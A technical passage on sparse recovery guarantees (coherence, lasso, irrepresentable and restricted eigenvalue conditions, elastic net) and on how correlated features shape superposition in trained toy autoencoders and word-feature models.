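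This failure needs a very regular support, one of about 10⁴¹ supports of the same size. Average-case results accept such failures in exchange for a much larger k. Candès and Plan assume uniformly random supports and random signs, as the average-case guarantee in Duarte and Eldar's review does, and allow values of any size. The theorem then requires

μ ≤ A₀ / log d  and  k ≤ c₀ d / (‖W‖² log d)

for some constants A₀ and c₀. Here ‖W‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For d unit-length directions in m dimensions, ‖W‖² is at least d/m, and a Gaussian W comes close to this when d is much larger than m. The permitted k is then of order m/log d. With 10,000 features at width 1,024, m/log d is about 111, compared with the 16 active features that coherence can certify.

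Under these conditions, the lasso reconstructs h almost as well as a decoder given the support, with a squared error larger by a factor of order log d. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank, 2013) states that, without noise, ℓ1 recovery returns f exactly with high probability. The earlier guarantee in Duarte and Eldar's review limited k to order 1/μ², whereas this one only requires the coherence to stay below a fixed level, and ‖W‖ determines how k can grow.

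The constants are too poor for the theorem to be applied at realistic widths. With the constants in Candès and Plan's proof, the coherence condition for 10,000 features would need a width above 9,900. The theorem describes how k can grow with m, but we can't use it to work out how many features a particular layer holds.

### Where the uniform draw enters the proof

Take a support I and collect its k feature directions in a matrix W_I. If these directions are linearly independent, ℓ1 recovery is exact as long as every inactive feature j satisfies

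| wⱼᵀ W_I (W_IᵀW_I)⁻¹ s | < 1

where s lists the signs of the active values. The left-hand side measures how well feature j could stand in for the active ones. If W_I nearly preserves lengths, the inverse in the middle changes little, and the expression is close to a sum of overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ with signs attached. When the signs are random, most of this sum cancels. What remains is typically about the square root of

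Qⱼ = Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the sum over all i in I

If Qⱼ is below a small constant divided by log d for every inactive feature, the inequality holds for all of them at once with high probability.

The uniform draw keeps Qⱼ small. Each feature belongs to the support with probability k/d, so the average of Qⱼ is at most k‖W‖²/d, and the theorem's limit on k keeps this below c₀/log d. This bound on the average depends only on how often each feature occurs. The proof must then show that Qⱼ stays close to its average for almost every support. It replaces the uniform draw with d independent coin flips, since the probability of failure under the uniform draw is at most twice that under the coin flips. Each flip adds at most μ² to Qⱼ, so when μ is small, Qⱼ can become large only if many unlikely flips occur.

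A theorem by Joel Tropp, which Candès and Plan restate, uses the same coin flips to show that W_I nearly preserves lengths. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) defines a property based on that conclusion. W has the statistical restricted isometry property if the usual inequality holds for all but a fraction ε of the supports of size k, with every support counted equally.

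When features occur together, a small average Qⱼ no longer ensures that Qⱼ is small for almost every support. Suppose wⱼ has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 20 feature directions, and each of those features is active on 0.5% of inputs. These features add 0.004 to the average of Qⱼ, whether or not they occur together. If they are independent, they add more than 0.08 on only about one input in 7,500. If they are always active together, they add 0.8 on one input in 200.

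### Mean interference does not depend on correlation

Reading features by inner products shows the same difference between an average and its spread. The squared interference on feature i is

Σ Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)(wᵢ · wₗ) fⱼ fₗ, with both sums over features other than i

Suppose the feature directions are random unit vectors, independent of one another and of the data. For j ≠ l, the product (wᵢ · wⱼ)(wᵢ · wₗ) has mean zero, because reversing wⱼ changes its sign and the reversed direction is just as likely. For j = l, the mean is 1/m, because the squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes sum to 1. Averaging over the directions and the inputs therefore gives

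mean squared interference = (1/m) Σ E[fⱼ²], with the sum over all j ≠ i

Correlation between features could affect this mean only through the products fⱼfₗ with j ≠ l, which have all dropped out. Each feature contributes its own second moment, however often it occurs with the others. For any particular W, the products do not cancel exactly, so some readouts have more interference than the mean and others less. The result also assumes that W is unrelated to the data, but training makes W depend on the data.

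The formula also holds for a single input, without averaging over inputs. If k features other than i are active with value 1, the mean squared interference is k/m. Inputs with many active features have more interference, and co-occurrence makes such inputs more common.

The table compares 10,000 independent features with 10,000 features grouped into 500 clusters of 20. Each cluster switches on and off as a whole, independently of the others. In both cases, each feature is active with value 1 on 0.5% of inputs, so 50 are active on average. The interference figures are for random directions at width 1,024, and the last row uses a normal approximation for the interference.

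| | Independent features | 500 clusters of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number active | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the number active | 7 | 32 |
| Inputs with no active features | almost none | 8% |
| Inputs with more than 80 active | 0.003% | 11% |
| Mean squared interference, all inputs | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Mean squared interference on a feature when it is active | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Share of inactive features with a readout above ½ | 1.2% | 1.8% |

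When features are independent, more than 80 are active on about 3 inputs in 100,000. When they are clustered, a guarantee would have to cover up to 220 active features to miss so few inputs. Clustering also raises the interference on an active feature by more than a third, because the other 19 features in its cluster are always active with it. This barely changes the mean over all inputs, since the feature is inactive on 99.5% of them.

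The clusters therefore don't change a linear readout's mean squared error on average, but they cause a thresholded readout to make about 50% more errors. The extra errors are concentrated on inputs with many active features. With 100 active features, about 5.5% of the inactive ones would have readouts above ½.

### A collision that depends on the support

Which features are active can matter as much as how many are active. For example, with the three directions at 120° in a plane, h = 0 whenever all three features are active with the same value. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, all three are active on one input in a million. If they always occur together, all three are active on one input in a hundred.

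Recovery can fail even when the three values are unequal. Adding the same amount to all three leaves h unchanged, so (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1, 0) produce the same activation. A decoder that minimizes the sum of nonnegative values always returns the version with a zero, so it is wrong whenever all three features are active.

A layer of width 1,024 has room for 512 such planes at right angles to each other, which together hold 1,536 features. If each feature fires independently on 1% of inputs, at least one plane has all three of its features active on about 0.05% of inputs. If the three features in each plane instead fire together as a group, and the groups are independent, this happens on 99.4% of inputs. W and the frequency of every feature are the same in both cases. The groups would do far less harm if the members of each one lay in different planes, because three separate groups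 would then have to fire at once to activate all three features in a plane. Training can produce such arrangements, but a random draw of W doesn't depend on which features are grouped.

### Supports with unequal frequencies

Candès and Plan noted that uniform supports describe images poorly, since the large wavelet coefficients of images tend to lie at low frequencies. They expected similar results for other distributions. In *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, Ruetz and Schnass (2020) proved such results for two ways of drawing the support.

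- Poisson sampling includes each feature i independently with its own probability pᵢ. The probabilities sum to k, so the support has k members on average.
- Rejective sampling draws supports in the same way but keeps only those with exactly k members.

Their conditions replace the uniform average of Qⱼ with the weighted sum Σ pᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², so a frequent feature must overlap less with the others, while rare features may overlap more. For ℓ1 recovery with random signs, this sum must be below a constant divided by log d for every j, and the coherence and a weighted operator norm must also be bounded.

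Neither distribution permits strong co-occurrence. Poisson sampling makes all features independent. Rejective sampling makes pairs slightly less likely to occur together, because each active feature takes up one of the k places. With equal probabilities and 50 of 10,000 features active, the chance that a feature is active drops from 0.5% to 0.49% once another is known to be. Neither model can represent a dog feature that is active whenever a poodle feature is, unless the dog feature is active on every input.

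Feature frequencies alone can be useful even when features depend on one another. In one test, Ruetz and Schnass measured 64 × 64 image patches with 512 frequency measurements, chosen either uniformly or with a preference for some frequencies. The preferential choice had a slightly higher coherence than the uniform one (0.98 compared with 0.89), but its largest weighted overlap, the square root of the sum above, was much smaller (0.84 compared with 3.80). ℓ1 recovery had a mean squared error of 0.06 with the preferential choice and 0.18 with the uniform one. The W with the smaller weighted overlap therefore gave the lower error, even though the wavelet coefficients of real patches depend on one another, which violates the model.

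Ruetz and Schnass also prove a result for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one feature per round. This result doesn't assume random signs, so it better fits features that are never negative. However, it works best when the active values fall off quickly from largest to smallest. If they are all equal, its conditions again limit k to order √m.

### Randomly chosen groups

Bajwa and colleagues allow strong co-occurrence, but only within known groups. They divide the features into N groups of J and assume that every set of K groups is equally likely to be active. All members of a group can then be active together whenever the group is active.

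Their first theorem gives conditions under which the directions of the active groups nearly preserve lengths.

- Within each group, the directions must be close to orthonormal.
- Between any two groups, the matrix of inner products must not lengthen any vector by more than a constant divided by log d.
- K must be at most of order N/(‖W‖² log d), and at most of order 1/(q² log d), where q is the root-mean-square of these lengthening factors between one group and all the others, for the worst group.

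The theorem excludes the three directions at 120° however the features are grouped. If the directions share a group, they are far from orthonormal. If they are in different groups, those groups overlap too much.

For the best choices of W, q² is of order J/m, and the theorem holds for JK = O(m/log d) active features. This is the same order as for independent features, so co-occurrence within suitable groups reduces this number by at most a constant factor. But the theorem only guarantees that the values can be found once the support is known.

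Their recovery theorem covers the decoder that minimises the sum of group lengths, which must also find the active groups. The theorem assumes that positive and negative values are equally likely and that the values in different groups are independent in direction, though signs within a group may be correlated. It also divides the limit involving q² by J. Even for the best W, the permitted number of active features is then of order m/(J log d), so the guarantee weakens as groups grow, and the factor of J is significant for clusters of 20.

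Bajwa and colleagues tested how much the overlaps matter, using random matrices with 5,000 features in groups of ten, at width 858. They stretched these matrices to vary their operator norm ‖W‖ and coherence. Recovery got worse as ‖W‖ increased, but mostly did not depend on the overlaps between individual directions.

The assumption of random supports now applies to groups instead of individual features, so a group of dog features and a group of veterinary features would have to occur together no more often than any other pair of groups. Bajwa and colleagues left less uniform ways of choosing the groups to future work.

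### Features that exclude each other

A more recent theorem allows dependence in the opposite direction. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, considers dictionaries such as large wavelet frames, in which some directions are almost identical. A random support would probably contain such a pair, and the pair would make the values hard to estimate. She draws features independently but discards every support in which two directions overlap by more than a threshold μ₀, so strongly overlapping features never occur together.

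If μ₀ is at most of order 1/log d and ‖W‖² is close to its minimum, the directions in such a support nearly preserve lengths with high probability for k up to order m/log d. This holds even when the coherence of the full W is close to 1. The three directions at 120° are harmless under this model because no two of them can be active at once. Like the first theorem for groups, this result concerns the values once the support is known, and does not show that ℓ1 recovery finds the support.

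The proof also shows why exclusion is easier to handle than co-occurrence. It goes through the features one at a time and considers the probability that each is active, given the ones already decided. Under exclusion, this probability never exceeds the original pᵢ, because earlier choices can only rule feature i out. In a cluster of 20 features that fire together, it would jump from 0.5% to 100% once one member was active, and the bound would fail.

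### The flip test

Dependence between features can also make recovery succeed where the standard guarantees fail. Adcock, Hansen and co-authors devised the flip test to find out whether the positions of the nonzero values matter. Bastounis and Hansen (2014), in *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing*, describe it as follows.

1. Take the wavelet coefficients f of an image, compute h = Wf and use ℓ1 recovery to estimate f.
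2. Reverse the order of the coefficients, measure the reversed vector with the same W and recover it in the same way.
3. Put the recovered coefficients back in their original order and compare the two errors.

The reversed vector contains the same values, so it is just as sparse. If W had restricted isometry at the relevant sparsity, the same error bound would hold for both vectors, because the bound depends only on how well the k largest values approximate the whole vector. In practice, the original image is recovered well and the reversed one badly. Bastounis and Hansen list nine applications where this happens, including magnetic resonance imaging, tomography and radio interferometry. In one of their examples, the test failed even with 97% of all possible measurements.

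They explain this with a simplified W that measures each wavelet level, meaning the coefficients at one scale, separately. Suppose there are l levels and an image has about s large coefficients in each. The finest level then needs only enough measurements to recover s coefficients. Restricted isometry at the image's total sparsity would require W to recover ls coefficients even if they were all in the finest level. Reversing the order of the coefficients moves many large ones into the finest level, where W has too few measurements to recover them.

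About three quarters of a two-dimensional image's wavelet coefficients are at the finest level, so about three quarters of a uniformly random support would fall there and cause similar trouble. This W works on real images but does poorly on most supports of the same size. With the clusters above, W could do well on most supports and still fail on the ones that occur. When W and the data are related, a guarantee that treats all supports alike can overestimate or underestimate how well W works on the supports that occur.

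Giving each feature its own weight does not solve the problem. Bastounis and Hansen consider weighted sparsity, which counts some coefficients more heavily than others. They construct vectors that have a weighted count no higher than that of a recoverable image but more nonzero coefficients in one level, and find cases where recovery fails. The relevant limit is on the number of nonzero coefficients in each level, and individual weights cannot express it.

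They therefore replace restricted isometry with a version that sets a separate sparsity limit for each level. Under further conditions, this guarantees recovery of every vector that respects the limits, wherever the nonzero values lie within each level. *On Asymptotic Incoherence and its Implications for Compressed Sensing of Inverse Problems* (2014) describes a matching variant of the flip test that shuffles coefficients only within levels, so the number of nonzero values in each level stays fixed.

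## Similar feature directions and ℓ1 recovery

Training can place related features along similar directions, which makes W more coherent than a random matrix. Even a decoder that knows such a W exactly may choose the wrong features, or choose the right ones but estimate their values poorly. How often this happens depends on which similar features are active together.

### A direction between two others

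Let w₁ and w₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose W also contains the unit vector halfway between them, w₃ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, then h = w₁ + w₂ = √2 w₃. The true code (1, 1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 2, while the code (0, 0, √2) has a norm of about 1.41. ℓ1 recovery therefore returns feature 3, which is inactive, and misses both active features, although it reconstructs h exactly.

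The same thing happens for any two positive values a ≥ b. Every vector with the same activation has the form

(a − t/√2, b − t/√2, t)

As t rises from zero, the first two entries fall by √2 t in total and the third rises by only t, so the ℓ1 norm falls. It reaches its minimum at t = √2 b, where the second entry is zero. ℓ1 recovery returns (a − b, 0, √2 b), which replaces the weaker feature with the composite and underestimates the stronger one. For example, (3, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1.41).

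If the two values have opposite signs, adding w₃ reduces the magnitude of one and increases that of the other by the same amount. The coefficient on w₃ therefore increases the total ℓ1 norm, and ℓ1 recovery returns the true code. But if the features are never negative, their active values always have the same sign, so the error occurs on every input where features 1 and 2 are both active.

Searching for the sparsest code would not help. When a = b, the sparsest code uses only the composite, and otherwise the true code and the wrong one both have two nonzero values. The decoder would need other information, such as how often each combination of features occurs.

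### When the lasso finds the right support

When h contains noise, the usual decoder is the lasso, which minimizes

½‖h − Wx‖² + λ Σ |xᵢ|

Statisticians use the lasso for regression. In that setting, each column of W holds one variable measured on m subjects, f lists the effects of the variables, and h lists the outcomes. Correlated variables in regression correspond to features with similar directions, but those features need not occur together.

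Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso selects the right variables. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has found the correct support I and the correct signs s. Its penalty still pulls the values towards zero, which leaves part of h unexplained:

r = λ W_I (W_IᵀW_I)⁻¹ s

An inactive feature j stays at zero only if its inner product with r is at most λ in absolute value. Dividing by λ gives the expression that appeared in the proof for random supports. The irrepresentable condition requires, for every inactive feature j,

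| wⱼᵀ W_I (W_IᵀW_I)⁻¹ s | < 1

Zhao and Yu proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right support and signs as the number of measurements grows, except when the expression approaches 1. They proved necessity only for a fixed number of features.

In the composite example, w₃ has an inner product of 1/√2 with each active direction, so the expression equals |s₁ + s₂|/√2, which is √2 when the signs are equal and 0 when they are opposite.

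The largest inner product is a poor guide to whether the condition holds. If one feature is active and an inactive direction has an inner product of 0.9 with it, the expression is 0.9 and the condition holds. Now suppose the inactive direction is the normalized sum of 16 orthogonal feature directions. Its inner product with each is only 0.25, but if all 16 features are active with positive values, the expression is 4 and the condition fails.

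Zhao and Yu also checked how often the condition holds for random covariance matrices. Their procedure is equivalent to drawing d random directions in d dimensions and making all the active values positive. With 64 directions and 8 active features, the condition held in 68.6% of 1,000 draws. With 256 directions, it held in 19.5% of draws for 32 active features and in none for 64. This test has no more features than dimensions, so only f fits a noiseless h exactly, but the lasso would still usually select extra features.

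A dictionary with more features than dimensions must violate the condition on some supports but can satisfy it on others. If m linearly independent directions are active, they can represent every other direction, and some choice of signs brings the expression to at least 1. If only one feature is active, the condition holds unless another direction is exactly parallel to it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, state that such dictionaries necessarily violate the condition in language models, but whether it fails on the supports that actually occur is an empirical question.

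### Small errors with the wrong support

A second example from Zhao and Yu gives the composite a small component of its own:

w₃ = ⅔w₁ + ⅔w₂ + ⅓e

where e is a unit vector orthogonal to w₁ and w₂. The three directions are now linearly independent, so without noise there is only one explanation of h. However, the irrepresentable expression is 4/3 for equal signs. If the true code is (2, 3, 0) and λ is below 2/3, the lasso returns

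(2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ, 3λ)

At λ = 0.1, the lasso estimate is (1.7, 2.7, 0.3). Reducing λ brings the estimate closer to the true values, but feature 3 remains active for every λ above zero. In a simulation with 1,000 noisy measurements, Zhao and Yu found that the lasso selected feature 3 first and never dropped it. When they changed the first true value to −2, the lasso recovered the correct support at a suitable λ.

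The restricted eigenvalue condition guarantees small errors in the values without requiring the right support. For a support S of size k, take all vectors v whose entries outside S have absolute values that sum to at most α times the sum inside S. The condition requires a constant γ > 0 such that, for all these vectors and every such S,

‖Wv‖² ≥ γ²‖v‖²

With α = 3 and a suitable λ, the lasso's error vector is one of these vectors, so a large error in f would cause a noticeable error in h. If each entry of h has noise with standard deviation σ, the length of the lasso's error in f is at most on the order of σ√(k log d), with a constant that depends on γ. A decoder given the support would have an error of about σ√k if the active directions were nearly orthogonal.

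The exact composite violates the condition because W maps (1, 1, −√2) to zero. The version with its own component satisfies it with γ² of about 0.06. If all the true values are well above the error, the decoder can then find the right support by discarding small values. For (1.7, 2.7, 0.3), a threshold of 1 would do this.

### Correlated random directions

Restricted isometry limits how much W can shorten or lengthen a sparse vector, while the restricted eigenvalue condition only limits how much W can shorten a vector. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Restricted Eigenvalue Properties for Correlated Gaussian Designs*, used this difference to prove guarantees for similar feature directions. They draw each row of W from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. After scaling, the inner product between two feature directions is close to the corresponding entry of Σ. If Σ satisfies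 the restricted eigenvalue condition and m is at least of order k log d, then W also satisfies the condition with high probability, but with a smaller γ.

In one of their examples, every pair of directions has an inner product of about a. Among k such directions, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which W can change a squared length is about

(1 + a(k − 1)) / (1 − a)

For 20 features and a = 0.5, this ratio is 21, whereas restricted isometry with δ = 1/3 allows at most 2. Coherence would guarantee recovery only when a single feature is active. The restricted eigenvalue condition still holds at a width of order k log d. The constant in this width grows like 1/(1 − a), so the sufficient width is twice as large at a = 0.5 as at a = 0, and ten times as large at a = 0.9.

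These directions are similar because they all contain the same shared vector, but each also has its own component, which the decoder can use to tell it apart from the others. The exact composite has no such component. Even with these components, finding the right support is harder. With 20 active features, all positive, and a = 0.5, the irrepresentable expression computed from Σ is about 0.95, so small random deviations in W could push it above 1.

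The theorem does not give a usable width for a real layer. With its stated constants, 20 active features out of 10,000 at a = 0.5 would need a width of about 1.9 million, though Raskutti and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants. They also leave open how to check the condition for a given matrix, such as the weights of a trained network.

### Noise when two similar features are active

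Even when the support is known, similar directions make it harder to separate the contributions of co-active features. Suppose two active features have directions with an inner product of 0.5, and least squares estimates their values from an h with noise of variance σ² in each entry. The Gram matrix, which contains the directions' inner products, has eigenvalue 1.5 for the sum of the two values and 0.5 for their difference. The variance from noise is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so the estimated difference has three times the variance of the estimated sum.

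| Inner product | Variance of the estimated sum | Variance of the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 4σ² |
| 0.9 | 1.05σ² | 20σ² |

At an inner product of 0.5, the estimate of the difference between the two features' values has twice the variance it would have for orthogonal directions, while the estimate of their sum becomes more accurate. The decoder can therefore estimate the pair's total activity more accurately, but it is less accurate at dividing that total between the two features. If only one feature is active and the decoder is told which one, the variance of its estimated value is σ², whatever the other direction is, so how often the extra noise matters depends on how often the features occur together.

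### Recovering the activation without the features

Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010), in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, avoid the problem of similar directions by recovering only h. Their example has two identical columns, w₁ = w₂. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and every mixture of them produce the same h, so a decoder can recover h whichever code is correct, but no decoder can recover f.

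In this setting, the decoder receives only a smaller set of measurements y = Ah, possibly with noise. Among the activations g that agree with these measurements, it chooses the one with the smallest ‖Wᵀg‖₁, the sum of the absolute inner products of g with all the feature directions. This method, called ℓ1-analysis, recovers an activation without choosing a code for it.

Their theorem assumes that W is a tight frame, meaning that, after scaling, the inner products Wᵀh have the same length as h for every h. With a Gaussian A and of order s log(d/s) measurements, the error in h is at most a constant times the noise level plus a constant times

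‖Wᵀh − (Wᵀh)ₛ‖₁ / √s

where (Wᵀh)ₛ keeps only the s largest inner products. There is no condition on coherence, and some columns may even be identical.

One of their examples combines spikes and sinusoids. In a signal of 256 samples, 16 evenly spaced spikes of value 1 add up to the same signal as 16 sinusoids of value 1. Both codes have 16 nonzero entries and an ℓ1 norm of 16, so neither sparsity nor the ℓ1 norm can determine which is correct. But only 32 of the 512 inner products are nonzero, so the theorem guarantees recovery of the signal.

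The guarantee is useful only when a few inner products are much larger than the rest, and a sparse f does not ensure this. With 10,000 random directions at width 1,024 and 50 active features of value 1, the inner products with the active directions add up to about 50. Those with the inactive directions come from interference and are individually smaller, but their absolute values add up to about 1,750, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the error. *ℓ¹-Analysis Minimization and Generalized (Co-)Sparsity* (2017) adds that theories of this kind are far from explaining how well the method performs when W is highly redundant and coherent.

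Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can read h directly from the network and want to know f. An accurate reconstruction of h is not enough to identify f, because a decoder or a sparse autoencoder may have built the reconstruction from composites.

### The elastic net

The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso:

½‖h − Wx‖² + λ₁ Σ |xᵢ| + λ₂ Σ xᵢ²

If two directions are identical and h = 2w₁, the codes (2, 0) and (1, 1) both reconstruct h and have the same ℓ1 norm. Their sums of squares are 4 and 2, so the elastic net chooses (1, 1). More generally, it tends to share a contribution among similar directions, whereas the lasso may choose one of them almost arbitrarily. Sharing makes the result more stable, but the recovered code will have two active features even if only one was active.

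The squared penalty also adds 2λ₂ to every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. For the two directions with an inner product of 0.5, setting λ₂ = 0.25 raises the eigenvalues from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 1. This reduces the variance of the estimated difference from 4σ² to σ², but it biases the estimates. Even without noise and with λ₁ = 0, true values of 3 and 1 are estimated as 2 and 1, which understates both their total and their difference.

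The elastic net does not solve the composite problem either. For h = w₁ + w₂, with λ₁ = λ₂ and both close to zero, it returns coefficients of about (0.43, 0.43, 0.81). The true features are active again, but at less than half their values, and the composite still has the largest coefficient. Chaudhry and colleagues also warn that the extra shrinkage and grouping can make features harder to interpret.

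A modified elastic net is meant to reduce the shrinkage in sparse autoencoders by giving each latent its own ℓ1 penalty, which is lower for latents that have been more active during training. A synthetic test used 1,024 directions at width 256, with 16 features active at a time. When the directions shared a strong common component, with an expected inner product of about 0.9, more than 95% of the latents in a standard autoencoder that keeps only the largest latents never became active, compared with about 41% with the modified elastic net. However, a latent that does become active may still represent a composite of several features.

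## How trained toy models arrange correlated features

The directions in a trained network depend on which features occur together, unlike those in a random W. Researchers have studied the resulting arrangements in small networks whose true features they know.

### Pairs that share a dimension

A calculation with two features and one dimension shows how much co-occurrence matters. Each feature is active with probability p, and its active values are uniform between 0 and 1. The network reconstructs f as ReLU(WᵀWf), without a bias. The table gives the mean squared error, summed over both features.

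| Arrangement | Always active together, values independent | Never active together |
|---|---|---|
| Store one feature and drop the other | p/3 | p/3 |
| Same direction, so each readout is half the sum | p/12 | p/3 |
| Opposite directions | p/3 | 0 |

The features have the same frequencies and values in both columns. Of the three choices, sharing a direction is best when the features always occur together, and using opposite directions is best when they never do.

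Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Besides the correlated sets described earlier, they built anticorrelated sets, in which at most one randomly chosen feature is active at a time. The networks tended to give the features in these sets opposite directions. They also placed correlated features at right angles when the layer had enough room. With less room, the directions of correlated features lay close together, and with less still, the features merged into one direction that stored only their sum.

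In a toy model of width two with six features in three correlated pairs, the feature directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side when the features were rare. As the features became more frequent, partners moved together until they merged and the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance in the data. At width three, two correlated sets of three features often formed the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite a member of the other set and at right angles to the other two members of its own.

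In all these experiments, the researchers chose the correlations themselves, and the patterns were simple. Words in ordinary text have much more varied ones.

### Words as features

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the presence of individual words as features. They call their setting Bag-of-Words Superposition, because it ignores word order and counts. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they took the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words and prepositions. They joined every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample. A feature is 1 if its word occurs anywhere in the sample and 0 otherwise. This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples.

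Their autoencoder has the same form as the network of Elhage and colleagues, with a layer of width m and the reconstruction

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Its weights are tied, meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's W instead of learning its own weights. For a single feature, this becomes

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ ), with Iᵢ = Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over all j ≠ i

The first term is the signal and Iᵢ is the interference. If features are rare and nearly independent, Iᵢ is only weakly related to fᵢ and acts as noise. The network can then keep ‖wᵢ‖² near 1 to preserve the signal and use a negative bias with the ReLU to remove small positive interference. This works best when the directions overlap little.

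### When interference is proportional to the signal

For correlated features, Iᵢ can contain information about fᵢ. Prieto and colleagues show this for a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU. If we measure each feature from its mean, no bias is needed, and the best choice of WᵀW is the orthogonal projection onto the m directions of greatest variance. Write εᵢ = fᵢ − f̂ᵢ for the remaining error. Since f̂ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Iᵢ, rearranging gives

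Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ − εᵢ

If the feature covariance has rank at most m, all the variation in the features fits into m dimensions. The projection then loses nothing, so εᵢ is zero and

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

The interference is now proportional to the signal and supplies exactly the part of the value that the signal term lacks.

For example, twelve features can be spaced around a circle so that the value of feature i, measured from its mean, is cos(θ − 30°·i), where the angle θ varies between inputs. All twelve values depend only on cos θ and sin θ, so their covariance has rank two. At width two, the best feature directions point to the twelve hours of a clock face and have squared length 1/6. A feature's own signal therefore supplies one sixth of its readout and interference the other five sixths, yet every readout is exact without a ReLU.

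Such an autoencoder reads twelve features from two dimensions, but those features contain only two independent numbers. If one feature changed independently of the others, the readouts would be wrong. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some variance always lies outside the m dimensions. The resulting εᵢ can give inactive features a positive readout, and a ReLU with a negative bias still helps remove these false positives.

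### Why weight decay favours shared directions

Weight decay, a common training method, pulls all weights towards zero and so favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Filtering out interference requires directions of about unit length, so storing all d features this way gives a sum near d. For the projection, the sum is the trace of WᵀW, which equals its rank m. With 10,000 words at width 1,000, the sums are about 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for the projection.

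This comparison overstates the difference when a filtering network leaves some features out. If the network stored only 2,000 words, as 1,000 opposite pairs, its sum would be about 2,000, twice the projection's. Weight decay would still favour the projection, but whether training reaches it also depends on how well each solution reconstructs the data.

Prieto and colleagues mapped the word directions with UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other in a plane. At width 200, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened as the width grew to 800 but reappeared with weight decay. Similar clusters appeared with two other mapping methods and with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

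### Twelve synthetic months at different widths

To see how the arrangement changes with width, Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU autoencoders on 12 binary features with cyclic correlations. They generated each input in three steps.

1. Choose one of twelve evenly spaced angles and add a little noise.
2. Give each feature a probability that is highest if its position on the circle matches this angle and falls with distance from it.
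3. Switch each feature on or off independently with its own probability.

Below width 6, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same circular arrangement as the linear one. From width 6 to 10, it stored the features as opposite pairs. At width 12, every feature had its own dimension and the circle disappeared from the weights.

Six is also the smallest width at which six opposite pairs can all be at right angles to each other. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, features on opposite sides of the circle are both active on only about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent, so pairing them causes few errors. About four of the 12 features are active on a typical input under these settings, so the experiment shows the effect of correlation more than the effect of sparsity.

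With the same data, the features formed a circle at one width and pairs at another, so a trained W may not reproduce the data's pattern of correlations.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In WikiText-103, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. PCA places the twelve month features in order around a circle. The month directions in a ReLU autoencoder of width 1,000 formed the same circle, and the directions for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

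Prieto and colleagues then trained a linear decoder, without a ReLU, to read the months. It explained 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98), although no two month directions were orthogonal. They call this linear superposition, where the directions overlap but a linear decoder can still read the features to the required accuracy. In non-linear superposition, only a non-linear decoder can reach that accuracy.

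The circle cannot account for all of this accuracy, because a passage may mention almost any combination of months and two coordinates are not enough to identify the combination. The month directions must therefore also differ outside the plane of the circle, and a three-dimensional plot shows a further wave-like pattern.

A more direct test of constructive interference compares a word's readout in context with its readout when no other word is active. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on validation data but close to zero when each word was presented alone. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words brought its readout closer to 1. The same was true in 81% of samples for "Christmas", which had a readout of only about 0.2 on its own and a higher one with words such as "December". For "mbar", a unit of air pressure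 that occurs with words like "barometric", the other words improved the readout in every sample.

The ReLU and the negative bias also affect how the network reads correlated features. Suppose the word "Beatles" contributes 0.8 to its own readout, its usual context contributes another 0.8, and the bias is −0.8. After the ReLU, the readout is 0.8 if the word appears in its usual context, and 0 if only the word or only the context is present. This avoids a false positive when a text discusses the band's members without using the word, but it also misses the word in an unrelated text. The readout therefore depends on the word and its context occurring together, and is least reliable on inputs that break this correlation.

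### How many words a linear decoder can read

The months and the Beatles are hand-picked examples. Prieto and colleagues also tested all 10,000 words in a model of width 800, with a threshold of 0.5 for the accuracy score. They found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 words in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words were in neither group.

The linear group has fewer words than the layer has dimensions, so this count doesn't show that constructive interference lets a linear decoder read more than m features. Most of the words above the threshold needed a non-linear decoder, though context may also have helped with them.

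Frequency also affects the width at which the directions for a group of words stop overlapping. As the width grew, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement.

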